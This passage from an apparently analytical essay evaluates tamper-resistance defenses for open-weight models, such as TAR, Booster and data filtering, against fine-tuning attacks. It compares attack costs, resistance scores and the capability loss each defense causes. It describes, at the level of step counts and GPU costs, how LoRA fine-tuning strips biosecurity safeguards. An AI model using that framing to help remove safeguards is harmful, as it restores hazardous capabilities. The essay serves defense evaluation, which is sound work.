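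These results give a rough upper bound on the attacker's cost. If each of the 40 trials cost as much as the 1,000-step attack priced earlier at $1.10, a full search would cost $44. An attacker who started with good settings would pay less. Hossain and colleagues don't report how many trials each attack needed before it first succeeded, though that number would be the most useful one for a developer.

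They come closer to estimating the attacker's effort in an experiment with a weaker attack, limited to 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. When they tuned the Booster defense to this attack, harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on a Qwen model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 on every model, whatever the defense. So Booster does make the Qwen model harder to attack, but it stops working at some strength between the two attacks. Testing several strengths in between would show where.

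Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, measure the whole course of an attack, because a model that stays safe for 400 steps is harder to attack than one that fails after 50, even if both end up the same. At each step t they multiply two scores:

resistance(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

Safety is the share of WMDP-Bio questions that the model gets wrong. Capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The score is the product of safety and capability, added up over the attack and estimated from measurements every 100 steps. The published scores are all below 1, so the total appears to have been divided by the number of steps.

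Take two models whose capability stays at 0.6 and whose safety drops from 0.7 to 0.4 during a 500-step attack. Both end at 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the drop comes at step 400, the average is:

0.6 × (400 × 0.7 + 100 × 0.4) / 500 = 0.384

If it comes at step 50, the average is 0.258. The score differs between two models that would get equal results on a test at the end.

Dahlgren and Muhamed ran four 500-step attacks on eleven models, including these:

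| Model | Average resistance |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, no tamper defense | 0.358 |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no tamper defense | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking | 0.297 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, no tamper defense | 0.194 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

The paper elsewhere gives TAR's score as 0.161, which is still the lowest. Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that latent adversarial training beats no defense. But the difference is only 0.005, and with 100 questions per test, each accuracy has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. The undefended model is also a newer version of Llama. These results don't show that any of the three defenses helps.

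The score also doesn't measure how much an attack costs. A capable model with no tamper defense can score well, as Phi-3-Mini did. At the GPU price given earlier, an attacker pays about 40 cents more to break a model that lasts until step 400 than one that lasts until step 50. Measuring the whole course of an attack would be more useful over 50,000 steps than over 500 if researchers also reported when the model first crossed a dangerous level, because an attacker can stop there and keep that copy.

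### What ordinary users pay

A defense also makes a model less useful to people who have no interest in hazardous biology, and TAR makes it much less useful. Qi and colleagues found that scores on school math problems (the GSM8K test) dropped from 74% to 5%, and Hossain and colleagues measured a fall from about 45% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. They attribute 8 points of that fall to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers.

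Dahlgren and Muhamed's results suggest that the damage can even be mistaken for safety. Their TAR model averaged 0.917 for safety during the attacks, meaning it got only about 8% of the biology questions right. A model that had only forgotten the subject would still get about 25% by guessing. The TAR model was probably failing to give usable answers at all, and its capability score of 0.144 is consistent with this.

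This damage affects attackers too. When Hossain and colleagues raised the TAR model's harmfulness to about 0.76, the model was compliant but had little ability. But a developer willing to lose that much ability could more simply release a smaller model. The undefended 1-billion-parameter Llama scored higher for resistance than the 8-billion-parameter model with TAR, partly because a small model starts with less knowledge of hazardous biology.

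Filtering looks much better by this standard. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. But a developer has to choose filtering before pretraining. Researchers with a legitimate need for the missing biology also lose it, and the strict filter was designed to err on the side of removing too much. The filtered models were also well behind other open models of their size, so the effect on a state-of-the-art model is uncertain.

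For a developer who is about to pretrain a model anyway, filtering is therefore probably worth having even if it raises an attacker's costs only modestly. The published version of TAR isn't worth having, because the model loses most of its mathematical ability and a LoRA attack can still remove the protection.

### A claim that somebody could test

In the abstract of the TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claim that attackers can't remove the safeguards "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning". A reader can't tell from this how many hundreds they mean, which kinds of fine-tuning, how many attempts, or what counts as removal. Here is the same kind of claim written as a statement of cost, with invented numbers:

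> An attacker has the released weights, a collection of hazardous biology text, and $1,000 to spend on GPUs at $2 an hour. The attacker can use any kind of fine-tuning, including LoRA, and make as many attempts as the money covers, but can't raise the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio above 40% without lowering its MMLU-Pro score by more than 10%. When we protected the same model with RMU instead, the cheapest successful attack cost $1. Our safeguard lowers the model's MMLU-Pro score by 2 points before any attack. We tried 40 settings for each of nine fine-tuning attacks and report the worst result for each. The claim doesn't cover prompts, or changes to the weights by means other than fine-tuning.

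The attacker in this claim already has the data, because somebody else may have paid for it. The $1,000 covers failed attempts as well as the one that works, so the developer doesn't need a separate limit on attempts. From the RMU figure, a reader can calculate that the safeguard adds $999 to the attacker's cost.

Tamirisa and colleagues couldn't make this claim about TAR. Their own LoRA attacks raised biology accuracy above 60% in 500 steps, and at the same GPU price even 500 steps of full fine-tuning cost about 55 cents. If someone made the claim about another defense, a critic could refute it by producing, for $1,000 or less in GPU costs, a model that scores above 40% and still does well on MMLU-Pro.
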